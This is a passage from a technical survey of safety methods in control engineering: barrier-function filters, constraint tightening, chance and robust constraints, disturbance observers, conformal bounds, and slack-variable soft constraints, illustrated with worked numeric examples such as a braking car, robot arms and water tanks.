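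Every state in the larger set satisfies the original constraints, so a state between the two sets has not yet violated them. The design therefore has both a margin and a way to recover. The drawback is a smaller set for normal operation. A larger artificial disturbance allows a wider recovery zone but shrinks that set further.

In a simulation of five linked pendulums, with ten state variables, random proposed actions and s = 0.3, the smaller set was 90% of the size of the larger one. When the state started inside the larger set but outside the smaller one, it consistently returned to the smaller set.

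The theorem covers recovery only after a disturbance has ended. In the discrete calculation, a constant loss of δ per step can hold h at −δ/0.3. The larger set, from which the state can recover, ends at h = −0.11, so a policy that always pushed outward could carry the state out of that set if δ exceeded about 0.033.

Wabersich and colleagues also ran the filter on a real electric motor, where it limited the currents while sampling every 150 microseconds. They solved the optimisation in advance and stored the solution as 127 regions with a simple formula for each. The worst-case computing time was 28.04 microseconds, less than a fifth of the sampling interval. Lowering s made the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly, as intended. But the motor's inner control loop kept the currents inside the set throughout, so the experiment did not test recovery.

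### Errors in the estimated state

All of these filters need the current state, which in practice must be estimated. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) treat an estimation error as a disturbance in the action. If the controller's action changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, an estimation error of r changes the action by at most Lr.

They then strengthen the barrier condition with a general class of terms. A simple case is

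p + qu ≥ −αh + c₁|q| + c₂|q|²,

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Under an action disturbance of size up to δ,

dh/dt ≥ −αh + (c₁ − δ)|q| + c₂|q|².

If δ is at most c₁, both added terms are zero or more, and the original set stays invariant. If δ is larger, completing the square as before gives

h ≥ −(δ − c₁)²/(4c₂α).

Setting c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1/ε gives the bound of Alan and colleagues. The squared term alone therefore guarantees only that the state stays in a larger set, however small the disturbance. The linear term keeps the state in the original set for disturbances up to a threshold.

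For estimation errors, the threshold is r = c₁/L. Raising c₁ does not always raise the threshold, because a larger c₁ can also make the controller react more sharply to the state, which increases L. Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend starting with small constants and increasing them gradually.

They simulated a robot that had to stay within 1 metre of the centre of a corridor while following a path that swung 2 metres to either side. At every moment they chose an estimation error that made the robot appear further inside the corridor than it was. The ordinary barrier filter failed with an error parameter of 0.1. With the squared term alone, the violations were smaller but still occurred at 0.1 and above. With both terms, the robot stayed inside the corridor up to an error threshold that depended on the constants. But with c₁ = c₂ = 2 and an error parameter of 0.1, it stayed close to the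 centre and hardly followed the path.

### When no action meets the condition

The bounds above assume that some allowed action satisfies the barrier condition, including at states outside the set. Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that the stronger condition can always be met if the original one can, but only when the actions have no limits. The journal version of the truck study likewise leaves actuator limits out of its framework.

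The braking car's h can never rise while the car moves forward, because b cannot exceed a. The gust in the last section left h at −0.4 metres, where the condition with α = 1 requires h to rise by at least 0.4 m/s. Braking cannot achieve this, so the filter's optimisation has no solution, the bound −δ/α no longer applies, and the software needs a fallback such as full braking.

Recovery requires braking power in reserve. If the designer computes h with a = 4 m/s² but the brakes can deliver 5 m/s², full braking at 10 m/s raises h at 2.5 m/s. With α = 1, the car can then meet the condition at that speed up to 2.5 metres outside the set. Predictive barrier functions derive h from a plan several steps long, which can include actuator limits.

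Wabersich and colleagues suggest replacing their exact barrier function h with a neural network when the computer is too slow for the optimisation. If the network's error is at most e everywhere, the guarantee weakens from staying in the set to converging to a neighbourhood of it whose size depends on e. Establishing e requires checking the network over the whole set, because learned boundaries can be least accurate where data are scarce, as Hao and colleagues found with their stopping boundary.

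Even a small, verified error can leave the filter without a usable action near the boundary. With the exact h, some action always keeps h from falling. With a network, the same action can appear to lower h by as much as 2e, so the filter is guaranteed to accept it only if sh is at least 2e, where h is the network's value. With e = 0.01 and s = 0.05, one of the values Wabersich and colleagues used in a steering simulation, the filter might reject that action wherever h is below 0.4. Other actions may still pass, but the proof no longer guarantees that one will. Raising s to 1 narrows this zone to h below 0.02, but makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly.

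## Safety margins from tightened, robust and chance constraints

A designer can keep a constraint hard and still allow for disturbances by moving the limit inward. In the one-state system with the limit x ≤ 1, the controller violated the limit on half the steps because it aimed at exactly 1. If it aims at 1 − m, only a disturbance larger than the margin m causes a violation.

For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the margin that allows a violation on a share ε of steps is

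m = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − ε),

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. *From Data to Predictive Control* (2024) applies the same formula at every step of a plan, with the predicted spread at that step in place of σ.

| Allowed violations per step | Margin | Chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps | Violations per step if σ doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64σ | almost 100% | 21% |
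| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 63% | 6.1% |
| 0.001% | 4.26σ | 1% | 1.6% |

The third column assumes that the noise is independent from step to step. If each step has a 0.1% chance of violating the constraint, the chance of 1,000 steps without a violation is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

Correlated noise changes this figure. In the extreme case where one random error persists for the whole run, only one run in 1,000 has any violations, but that run violates the limit at every step. Whatever the correlation, the chance of at least one violation is at most the per-step chance multiplied by the number of steps. A designer who wants at most a 1% risk over 1,000 steps can therefore allow 0.001% per step, which requires a margin of 4.26σ. For a million steps, the same calculation gives 5.61σ. The margin grows slowly with the number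 of steps, but no finite margin is enough for unlimited running time, because normally distributed noise is unbounded.

The formula also depends on the shape of the distribution, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (2025) notes that real noise is often not Gaussian. Its method requires only that the tails fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. For one variable, a standard bound for such noise gives a margin of 3.72σ at a 0.1% chance of violation per step, where σ may have to be somewhat larger than the true standard deviation. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, covering every possible distribution takes a margin of 31.6 standard deviations.

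### Worst-case and chance constraints

A worst-case constraint, also known as a robust constraint, must hold for every disturbance in a chosen bounded set W:

g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0 for all w in W.

A chance constraint must hold with a chosen probability:

P( g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The worst-case version rules out violations as long as every disturbance stays in W. It needs no probabilities, but it has to allow for very unlikely sequences, such as the largest disturbance in the same direction at every step. *Adaptive Stochastic MPC under Unknown Noise Distribution* (2022) models the noise as random to relax the constraint and recover some of the performance lost to worst-case planning.

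Schlüter (2019) explains in *A Constraint-Tightening Approach to Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control* that chance constraints allow violations with a given probability. They do not limit how large those violations are. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that a chance constraint on a single step does not necessarily give a guarantee for all steps together. In the table, the probability of a violation is 0.1% for a single step but 63% for all steps together.

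Robust and chance constraints can both be reduced to an ordinary hard constraint on a smaller set. Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, bound, with a probability such as 99.99%, how far random noise can carry the state from its predicted path. They shrink the safe set by that distance, and any standard predictive controller can then do the planning.

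A barrier filter can include the worst case directly. Liu, Alan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate*, subtract the largest loss that a disturbance can cause in one step. In the notation of the previous section, with δ as that loss, the condition is

h(predicted next state) − δ ≥ (1 − s)h(k).

If the policy always pushes toward the limit and the disturbance takes its worst value at every step, h settles at zero. With the same policy and no disturbance, h settles at δ/s, so s = 0.1 leaves a margin of ten times the one-step loss δ.

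### Tightening along a plan

A predictive controller usually plans as if there were no disturbance, so the true state gradually departs from the planned one. Suppose that feedback removes a fifth of the error e at each step:

e(i+1) = 0.8e(i) + w(i), with w between −0.01 and 0.01.

The largest possible error is 0.01 after one step, 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.018 after two and 0.0244 after three, and it levels off at 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05. The controller subtracts these amounts from the limit, so the planned state must stay below 0.99, then 0.982, then 0.9756, and eventually 0.95. This is called constraint tightening, and the band of possible states around the plan is called a tube.

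Without feedback, the errors add up and the tightening grows by 0.01 at every step. It reaches 0.2 after 20 steps and 1 after 100, at which point the plan has to stay below zero to respect a limit of 1. If the system also amplifies errors by 20% a step, the tightening reaches 1.87 after 20 steps. In *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019) note that methods without stabilising feedback become very conservative over long horizons.

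The feedback uses some of the actuator's range. In the example it may have to correct by up to 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the plan must leave that much of the range unused.

The gradual tightening also ensures that a valid plan still exists after each disturbance:

1. The controller applies the first action of its plan, and a disturbance of up to 0.01 moves the state.
2. It reuses the rest of the plan with the feedback corrections added. The shift shrinks to 0.008 one step later and 0.0064 after that.
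3. The old plan kept a distance of 0.018 from the limit at its second step. That step is now the first, which requires a distance of 0.01, so there is exactly enough room for the shift of 0.008.
4. The same holds at every later step. At the end of the plan, a suitable invariant set supplies one more valid action.

Frequent replanning is no substitute for this, as the one-state system illustrates.

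A chance constraint allows a smaller margin than the 0.05 needed for the worst case. If the disturbances are independent and uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, a margin of 0.036 limits the probability of a violation to 0.1% per step once the error has settled. But if a miscalibrated sensor makes the disturbance 0.01 at every step, the error settles at 0.05, and a plan at the edge of the smaller margin then violates the limit at every step.

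Köhler and colleagues consider it computationally impractical to search directly for a plan that satisfies the constraints under the worst disturbance sequence. Their method instead describes the tube with a few numbers and calculates its size during planning. The disturbance bound can depend on the state and action, so the controller avoids regions where a learned model is inaccurate.

In *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025) optimise the plan, the feedback and the error bound together. They prove that if a valid plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, and the constraints hold for every disturbance within the bound. In a rocket-landing test, each iteration took 19.7 milliseconds on average.

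### Disturbance observers

All these margins require a disturbance bound, which a learned model does not automatically provide. Estimating the disturbance during operation reduces the problem, because the margin then has to cover only the error in the estimate.

Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, do this for a barrier filter. Let b be the disturbance's effect on the rate of h. The observer compares the measured h with the model's prediction and adjusts its estimate b̂ so that

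db̂/dt = κ(b − b̂),

where κ is a gain that the designer chooses. If b changes at a rate of at most r, the error in the estimate settles to at most r/κ. A constant disturbance therefore needs no margin in the long run, however large it is. The barrier condition becomes

p + qu + b̂ ≥ −αh + m, with m at least r/κ.

In the simulation, a truck follows a car at 20 m/s over hills with slopes of up to 10 degrees. The steepest descent lowers the rate of h by about 3.3 m/s, but this effect changes by only about 1.1 m/s per second. With κ at about 1.1 per second, a margin m of 1 m/s is enough. On a level road with α = 0.25 per second, this margin adds about 4 metres to the following distance, whereas a fixed allowance for the steepest descent would add about 13 metres.

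The estimate can be poor at first. When its initial error was 10 m/s and the truck started exactly on the boundary of the set, the truck violated its required distance. The truck remained safe when it started further inside the set, by a margin of about 11 metres according to the paper's formula.

A higher gain makes the estimate converge faster, but delays limit how high the gain can be. With a delay of 0.8 seconds between command and response, Alan and colleagues used a gain of 0.55 per second, which raised m to 1.96 m/s. In a simulation with recorded traffic and road data, the truck still kept its distance. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, no combination of gain and α was stable.

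### An excavator and a robot arm

A larger comparison shows how much each approach reduces performance. *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an excavator with four joints and a robot arm with seven. Each joint must follow a path and stay within its limits while an unknown disturbance acts on it. The paper compares a plain filter that ignores the disturbance, a worst-case filter that assumes the largest possible disturbance at every moment, and a third filter that uses an observer's estimate of the disturbance.

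| Machine | Filter | Average time outside limits | Average tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excavator | Plain | 27.5% | 0.228 |
| Excavator | Worst-case | 0% | 0.374 |
| Excavator | Observer-based | 0% | 0.140 |
| Robot arm | Plain | 25.9% | 0.175 |
| Robot arm | Worst-case | 0% | 0.247 |
| Robot arm | Observer-based | 0% | 0.115 |

All three filters kept the same fixed margin, but the plain filter still crossed the limits. Zhang and colleagues had sized that margin for the observer's estimation error, which is much smaller than the whole disturbance. A margin therefore guarantees safety only if it is sized for the error that remains.

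The worst-case filter kept the joints far from their limits, but most of its extra tracking error on the excavator came from one joint. That joint had an error of 0.825, because the worst-case disturbance was large relative to what the joint could tolerate. The other three joints had an average error of 0.224, almost the same as the plain filter's 0.220.

Worst-case constraints can also leave no permitted action. In the robot-arm test, Zhang and colleagues had to reduce the disturbances on the last four joints because the worst-case filter would otherwise have had no solution.

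The observer's advantage depends on how fast the disturbance changes. In a further excavator test, the required margin was calculated from the true disturbance, which would not be available on a real machine. When the disturbance repeated every 24 seconds, the most demanding joint ended the run with a margin of 0.42, and the average tracking error was 0.160. When it repeated every 8 seconds, the margin was 1.00 and the error was 0.380, similar to the worst-case filter's error in the main test. All these results come from simulation, and the proof assumes that no violation occurs while the observer is still converging.

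### Conformal bounds from observed errors

An observer's error bound still requires a limit on how fast the disturbance changes. Conformal prediction estimates such limits from recorded errors. For a 90% bound, it takes roughly the value that 90% of past errors did not exceed. If the next error is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the errors is equally likely, it stays within the bound with at least 90% probability, whatever the distribution of the errors.

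*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (Liu, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compared control methods on a real seven-joint robot arm that had to stay on one side of a virtual wall while following a path that crossed it. With a plain barrier filter, the arm crossed the wall. An observer without an error bound improved safety, but violations continued. With a 90% conformal bound that the controller recalculated from recent data, the arm stayed on the safe side and closer to the wall than with fixed bounds.

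A 90% bound on each step does not automatically give 90% confidence over the entire movement. The controller runs 1,000 times a second, so the bound could fail about 100 times a second. Most of these failures need not cause a violation, because a violation also requires the error to push the arm towards the wall when the arm has no other safety margin.

Stricter bounds need more data. Without further assumptions, a 90% conformal bound needs at least 9 recorded errors, a 99.9% bound needs 999, and a 99.999% bound needs 99,999. Collecting 99,999 errors takes about 100 seconds at 1,000 steps a second, but conditions may change in that time.

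*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) handles repeated steps by treating each whole run as one data point, so its guarantee covers an entire run, provided that new runs resemble the recorded ones. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) reduces excess margin by letting the bound vary with the state and direction.

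Exchangeability is doubtful in control because the filter's actions affect the errors it later observes. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses observed prediction errors to adjust the threshold at which a learned filter takes over. However, according to *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026), guarantees from such online methods hold only on average over time.

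Trakas and colleagues instead start with a large margin known to be safe and collect evidence for a smaller one. In their introductory example, the evidence starts at 1. Each step multiplies it by 1.05 if the loss stays within the smaller margin and by 0.55 if the loss exceeds that margin. Once the evidence reaches 20, the controller may use the smaller margin. This takes 62 steps if there are no exceedances, and each exceedance undoes the gain from about 12 steps within the margin. If the true chance of exceedance is always 10% or more, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even when the controller influences its own data.

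Certifying a chance below 0.1% in the same way takes at least about 3,000 steps without an exceedance. The result also describes past conditions, so the method adds an allowance in case the risk increases. The method depends on the large initial margin, which the designer has to establish by other means.

### A budget for the total disturbance

A bound on each disturbance describes rare, short shocks poorly. If the bound covers the largest shock, the worst-case design must tolerate a shock of that size at every moment. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) instead bounds the total effort of the disturbance over time.

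The value J of a state is the least total disturbance that could cause a failure while a fixed fallback policy controls the machine. The filter leaves the task policy in control while J is above a threshold D, and otherwise switches to the fallback. If the machine starts with J at least D and the total disturbance stays below D, it cannot fail, because a failure after the last switch to the fallback would require a disturbance of at least D.

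For the motionless machine 1 metre from the unsafe region, J is 1 metre if effort means the size of the drift multiplied by its duration. The machine tolerates a drift of 5 m/s for a tenth of a second, but the earlier drift of a tenth of a millimetre per second moves it the full metre in under three hours.

J can differ greatly from distance to an obstacle. A car that has just passed an obstacle may still be close to it, but only a large disturbance could turn the car around and make it collide. The filter therefore permits close passes that a distance-based filter would prevent.

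In LEAP-CBF, So and colleagues learn J by reinforcement learning. An adversary learns to cause failures with as little disturbance as possible, while the fallback learns to make that harder. They compared the method with four other filters in simulation, using 200 random seeds for each setting. In one task, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five agents moving at 0.9 m/s, and an adversary sometimes pushed the agents towards it. Filters trained with a small bound on each disturbance gave too little protection, and those trained with a large bound restricted progress. LEAP-CBF achieved a better trade-off between protection and progress than all of them.

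It also performed best on hardware, where a four-legged robot had to visit four waypoints while a small drone repeatedly turned towards it. However, as So and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee applies to the exact J and does not automatically extend to the learned approximation.

### Choosing a margin by its cost

If violations cost money but do not endanger anyone, the designer can choose the margin by comparing its cost with the cost of violations. Suppose each unit of distance from the limit costs 1 in the one-state system, and each unit of violation costs 10. A slight increase in the margin costs 1 per unit on every step and saves 10 per unit on the steps that violate the limit. The added cost equals the saving when 10% of steps violate the limit, which for normal noise requires a margin of 1.28σ.

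*A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a simulated antibody production process. At least 35% of the product must have a certain sugar structure, and profit is highest at exactly 35%. In an introductory example, the average cost was 1.43 without a filter, 1.06 with a predictive filter and no margin, and 1.28 with a margin of 0.1. The large margin prevented violations but kept the process too far from its best operating point.

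Wang and colleagues then had the system tune the margin automatically. It measured the average cost with a slightly larger and a slightly smaller margin, moved the margin toward whichever had the lower cost, and repeated the process. The margin settled at 0.026, about 1.6% of the filter's limit on glucose consumption. The average cost was 0.53, compared with 1.34 without the filter. When they reduced the disturbances by 30%, a monitor detected the change in cost and restarted the tuning, which gave a margin of 0.021 and a cost of 0.38.

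This method needs no disturbance bound, but it must learn partly from violations, which would be unacceptable if a violation meant a collision with a person. It is also slow, because each cost estimate uses 48 measurements taken five minutes apart, or four hours of production.

Any margin can reduce performance, so *Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems* (2025) searches for the smallest tightening that still covers the assumed disturbances. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) notes that a target may also lie outside the tightened limits, in which case the machine settles permanently short of it.

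### When the disturbance exceeds the bound

A worst-case guarantee no longer applies once a disturbance leaves W. In the tightening example, the controller allows for disturbances of up to 0.01 and keeps a margin of 0.05. If the disturbance is constantly 0.012, the error settles at 0.06, and a state planned at the tightened limit ends up 0.01 beyond the true limit. This violation is five times the 0.002 by which the disturbance exceeds its bound, so a slightly larger disturbance than expected causes only a small violation, as with input-to-state safety.

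Slightly underestimating the disturbance has worse consequences for the braking car. Suppose the designer allows for rain by assuming a deceleration of 4 m/s² instead of 5, so that at 10 m/s the car starts braking 12.5 metres from the wall instead of 10. If the road is slightly worse than expected and the car decelerates at only 3.9 m/s², it hits the wall at about 1.6 m/s. The 2.5-metre margin is still useful, because without it the car would hit the wall at about 4.7 m/s.

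So and colleagues observed the same failure in simulation. When brief disturbances exceeded the bounds assumed by two worst-case filters, both filters allowed collisions.

A large disturbance can also leave a predictive controller without a valid plan before any constraint is violated. Suppose a gust leaves the car 11 metres from the wall at 10 m/s on a dry road. The car could still stop in time, but the planner assumes wet-road braking, which requires 12.5 metres, so it finds no valid plan and the controller needs a fallback.

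## Soft constraints in online optimisation and in training

The car in the last example could still have stopped in time, but its planner found no valid plan. Control engineers call this loss of feasibility. A solver with hard constraints then returns no action, even though the car needs to brake.

*Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees* (Zeilinger, Morari and Jones, 2014) describes one simple remedy, which drops the constraints for part of the plan until a valid plan exists. This can cause large violations whose size the designer cannot tune. A soft constraint stays in the problem throughout, with a penalty for each violation. If the penalty is high enough, the car's planner brakes fully, because that minimises the predicted overshoot. The planner assumes a wet road and predicts that the car will end up 1.5 metres beyond the wall, but the road is dry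 and the car stops a metre short of it.

### Slack variables and their penalties

With the slack variable ε(k), the softened constraint is

g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ ε(k), with ε(k) ≥ 0.

The penalty in the task cost is usually linear, ρε(k), or quadratic, qε(k)². Limits on the actions normally stay hard, because a brake cannot exceed its capacity, however large the penalty.

The optimal slack equals the size of the constraint violation, or zero if there is none. *ElastiQP* (2026), which presents a solver for robot control, uses this to show that adding slack variables is equivalent to adding a penalty on the violation directly to the objective. Softened inequalities therefore cannot make the problem infeasible, although contradictory equality constraints still can.

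A small example shows how the two penalties differ. Suppose a controller minimises (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The best permitted value is x = 1, where the objective is 1. Moving the limit to 1.01 would reduce the objective to about 0.98, a decrease of 2 per unit of relaxation. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint.

With a linear penalty, the controller minimises (x − 2)² + ρ × max(0, x − 1). Beyond the limit at x = 1, increasing x raises the penalty by ρ per unit. It also lowers the task cost, at a rate that starts at 2 per unit and shrinks to zero at x = 2. The controller therefore stops at the limit if ρ is 2 or more, but continues to x = 1.5 if ρ is 1.

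With a quadratic penalty, the controller minimises (x − 2)² + q × max(0, x − 1)², and the solution is x = 1 + 1/(1 + q).

| Penalty | Weight | Solution | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Quadratic | 9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Quadratic | 99 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

No finite weight on a quadratic penalty removes the constraint violation. *The Unified Separation Condition* (2026) explains that a quadratic penalty has zero slope at the limit, so a small step past the limit adds almost no penalty. A linear penalty has a kink there, so its full slope applies as soon as the limit is crossed. Raising the quadratic weight also makes the problem harder to solve numerically. With a weight of q = 999, the objective's curvature is a thousand times greater on one side of the limit than on the other.

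A quadratic penalty has the advantage of discouraging large violations more strongly than small, prolonged ones. It is ten times as large for a violation of 10 lasting one step as for a violation of 1 lasting ten steps, whereas a linear penalty is the same for both. Zeilinger and colleagues include both terms so that the linear term can enforce the limit and the quadratic term can shape any violation that remains.

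### When a soft constraint gives the hard answer

A penalty is exact if the softened problem has the same solutions as the hard one. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this for linear penalties under four conditions. In terms of a cost to minimise, they are:

- the cost and the constraint function are convex;
- some point satisfies the constraint strictly, with g below zero;
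- the hard problem has a solution;
- the weight ρ is greater than the multiplier λ.

Under the first three conditions, cost + λg is at least the best permitted cost at every point. At a point that violates the constraint, g is positive, so cost + ρg is even greater. This proves that every violating point is worse than the hard solution. In the example, (x − 2)² + 2(x − 1) equals (x − 1)² + 1, which is never below 1.

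The guarantee is weaker without convexity. *The Unified Separation Condition* gives a result for local minima, which are solutions better than all nearby ones, so a solver may stop at a plan that violates the constraint even though a safe plan exists elsewhere.

A predictive controller solves a new problem at every step, and the multiplier changes with the state. In the example, moving the target from 2 to 5 raises the multiplier from 2 to 8. The linear weight of 2, which was sufficient for the original target, now gives x = 4, three units beyond the limit.

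The weight therefore has to exceed the largest multiplier over all states from which the hard problem has a solution. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) gives a formula for this threshold but notes that it is difficult to evaluate, partly because the set of such states may have no explicit description. For a simplified version of the paper's problem, a conservative estimate can be found by solving a finite number of linear programs. If the weight is too large, the solver can no longer numerically detect differences in the task cost.

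A neural network that sets the task cost can also raise the multipliers. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) addresses this in a driving controller by fixing the sum of the cost weights that the network sets. This keeps the multipliers bounded, and in practice a fixed penalty weight on slack stays above them. Slack also helps during training, because the network learns from gradients that pass through the planner, and the planner provides no gradients when it has no solution.

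In practice, a "hard" constraint may be a soft one with a large weight. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of building control, implements its hard formulation this way. If the temperature limits can be met, the controller finds the same solution as a hard-constrained one. Otherwise, it minimises the task cost plus the weighted violation, and the violation approaches its smallest possible value as the weight increases.

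### Why a soft limit still needs a margin

An exact penalty gives the same solution as the hard constraint, including when that solution lies on the limit. In the one-state system with x ≤ 1, a controller with an exact penalty still aims at 1, so symmetric noise pushes the state over the limit on half of all steps. If the penalty weight is too low, the controller might aim at 1.5, and with noise of standard deviation 0.1 the state would then exceed the limit on practically every step.

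*GP--RL--MPC* (2026) states that soft constraints on predictions that ignore disturbances do not guarantee that the real system satisfies the constraints. In a chemical reactor example, the paper softens an upper limit of 2.4 mol/L on the product concentration but caps the slack, so the planned concentration may exceed 2.4 mol/L only up to a hard outer limit.

This arrangement can provide a margin if the outer limit is the one that matters for safety. Suppose the one-state controller has an exact soft limit at 0.7 and the true limit stays at 1. With the same noise of 0.1, the state exceeds 0.7 on half of all steps but exceeds 1 on only about one step in 740. The soft limit keeps the state away from danger in normal operation, and the controller still has an action to apply after a large disturbance. But if the optimisation also enforces the outer limit as a hard constraint, it can become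 infeasible at that limit.

Zeilinger and colleagues also combine the two approaches. They tighten the constraints to cover disturbances up to a chosen size and use slack for larger ones.

### Choosing which constraint to relax

A machine may be able to keep some of its limits only by breaking others. In *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems*, Quan, Jeddi and colleagues (2025) simulate a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Not reaching the pedestrian's predicted position remains a hard constraint, but the car can exceed its limits on deceleration and jerk (how abruptly the deceleration changes).

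Their controller first finds the smallest relaxation of the adjustable limits that lets the car stop in time, then plans the drive within the relaxed limits. It relaxes only the jerk limit if that is enough, and otherwise relaxes both the jerk and deceleration limits. To save computing time, neural networks predict whether each option will work and how much relaxation it needs.

After 2.5 seconds, the pedestrian was a metre closer than predicted. Relaxing the jerk limit alone would not have let the car stop in time, so the controller relaxed both the jerk and deceleration limits. About a second later, it could restore the deceleration limit, and the car stopped before reaching the pedestrian.

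Quan and colleagues also tried ordinary slack variables with fixed weights. The controller mainly relaxed jerk when the weight on deceleration was high, much like their own method, and mainly relaxed deceleration when the weight on jerk was high. They conclude that tuning the weights influences the order in which constraints are relaxed but cannot guarantee it.

Suppose that the penalty is 100 for coming a metre too close to a pedestrian and 1 for each unit of excess jerk. The plan with the lower total penalty keeps the distance if gaining that metre takes 50 units of jerk, but gives up the metre if it takes 200. A fixed ratio of weights enforces a strict priority only if it exceeds the largest increase in the lower-priority violation that could be needed to reduce the higher-priority violation by one unit. Solving a separate optimisation for each priority level avoids the problem but takes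 longer.

The guarantee from Quan and colleagues assumes that the pedestrian's position changes by no more than a certain amount between predictions, that the networks' errors stay within a known bound, and that some permitted relaxation is sufficient. If the position changes by more than that amount, their algorithm reports failure and exits, so the original problem returns. The approach also needs limits that can physically be exceeded, such as a deceleration limit set for comfort rather than one set by the grip of the tyres.

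*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) softens collision avoidance as well. It sorts driving rules into four tiers whose weights differ by orders of magnitude, with collisions and road boundaries in the top tier. Compliance with the safety rules was below 100%, which the paper attributes to this softening.

To save computing time and replan ten times a second, the controller uses a single slack variable for each tier at each step. As a result, once the car has to cross the road boundary by some amount, the shared slack also allows a collision constraint measured on the same scale to be violated by that amount with no extra penalty.

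### The water tanks

Softening the state constraints does not always keep the optimisation feasible. Many predictive controllers also have a terminal constraint, and after a large disturbance there may be no plan within the prediction horizon that reaches the terminal set.

Softening the terminal constraint too would restore feasibility, but Zeilinger and colleagues explain why the usual proof of stability would no longer hold. If the plan ends too far from the target, the actuators may be too weak for the extra action that the proof adds to the old plan. Even if they are strong enough, the slack penalties at the end of the plan may cancel the fall in cost on which the proof relies. Zeilinger and colleagues therefore only enlarge the terminal set, which restores feasibility over a larger region but not everywhere.

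Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances*, relax the plan's initial state instead. The plan may start from an imagined state rather than the measured one, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. It satisfies every constraint from the imagined state onward, including the terminal one, and the controller applies the plan's first action to the real machine. A valid plan always exists because the imagined state can be anywhere in the region where the hard-constrained problem has a solution.

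The method relies on the difference between the real and imagined states shrinking over time when both receive the same actions. This holds for water levels in draining tanks but not for the position of a car, because a car that starts 40 centimetres closer to the wall than the imagined one stays 40 centimetres closer under the same braking. Köhler and Zeilinger extend the method to systems that feedback can stabilise, but the limits on the actions must then be soft if disturbances are unbounded.

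They compared three controllers in a simulation of four connected water tanks. The target level in two of the tanks was 1.3, which lay on the boundary of the constraint set. There was no disturbance for the first 50 steps. The largest possible random disturbance then grew steadily to 0.05 per step at step 350 and shrank back to zero by step 650.

Without disturbances, the tracking errors of all three controllers were within 0.3% of each other. The hard-constrained controller lost feasibility soon after the disturbances began. The controller with softened state limits lasted longer but also lost feasibility, because its terminal constraint was still hard. The controller with the relaxed starting state kept working throughout, although the water levels fluctuated and violated their limits.

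A second comparison used a mass attached to a spring and a damper. The mass started at the edge of the region where the problem with hard constraints has a solution (distance 1.00) or further out. The table gives the total cost of the alternatives relative to that of the method with the relaxed starting state.

| Starting distance | Soft limits, original terminal set | Soft limits, larger terminal set | Soft limits, no terminal set |
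|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 116.2% |
| 1.52 | No plan | 102.4% | 109.0% |
| 4.00 | No plan | No plan | 96.7% |

Removing the terminal set guarantees a plan from every state, but it requires a terminal cost about a million times larger, which made the controller perform worse near the target. The method with the relaxed starting state found a plan from every state without this loss of performance. At a distance of 1.52, though, the other two methods that found a plan had violations 5–8% smaller.

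Köhler and Zeilinger prove that the total squared violation is at most a constant times the total squared disturbance, plus terms for the starting state and the chosen weight. The constants do not grow with the weight, whereas with ordinary slack penalties a large weight can amplify the effect of disturbances. The bound is mainly qualitative because its constants are hard to calculate. Köhler and Zeilinger recommend robust designs when violations are intolerable and show how to add one to their own method.

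### Penalties and entropy in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use the same idea by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the machine fails. Multiplier methods adjust this price during training, whereas here the designer sets it in advance. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues combine such a penalty with the entropy regularisation described earlier. The policy maximises the expected value of

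Σ γᵏ × (reward + τ × entropy − p × failure cost),

where γ is the discount factor, p is the penalty and τ, the temperature, sets the value of randomness.

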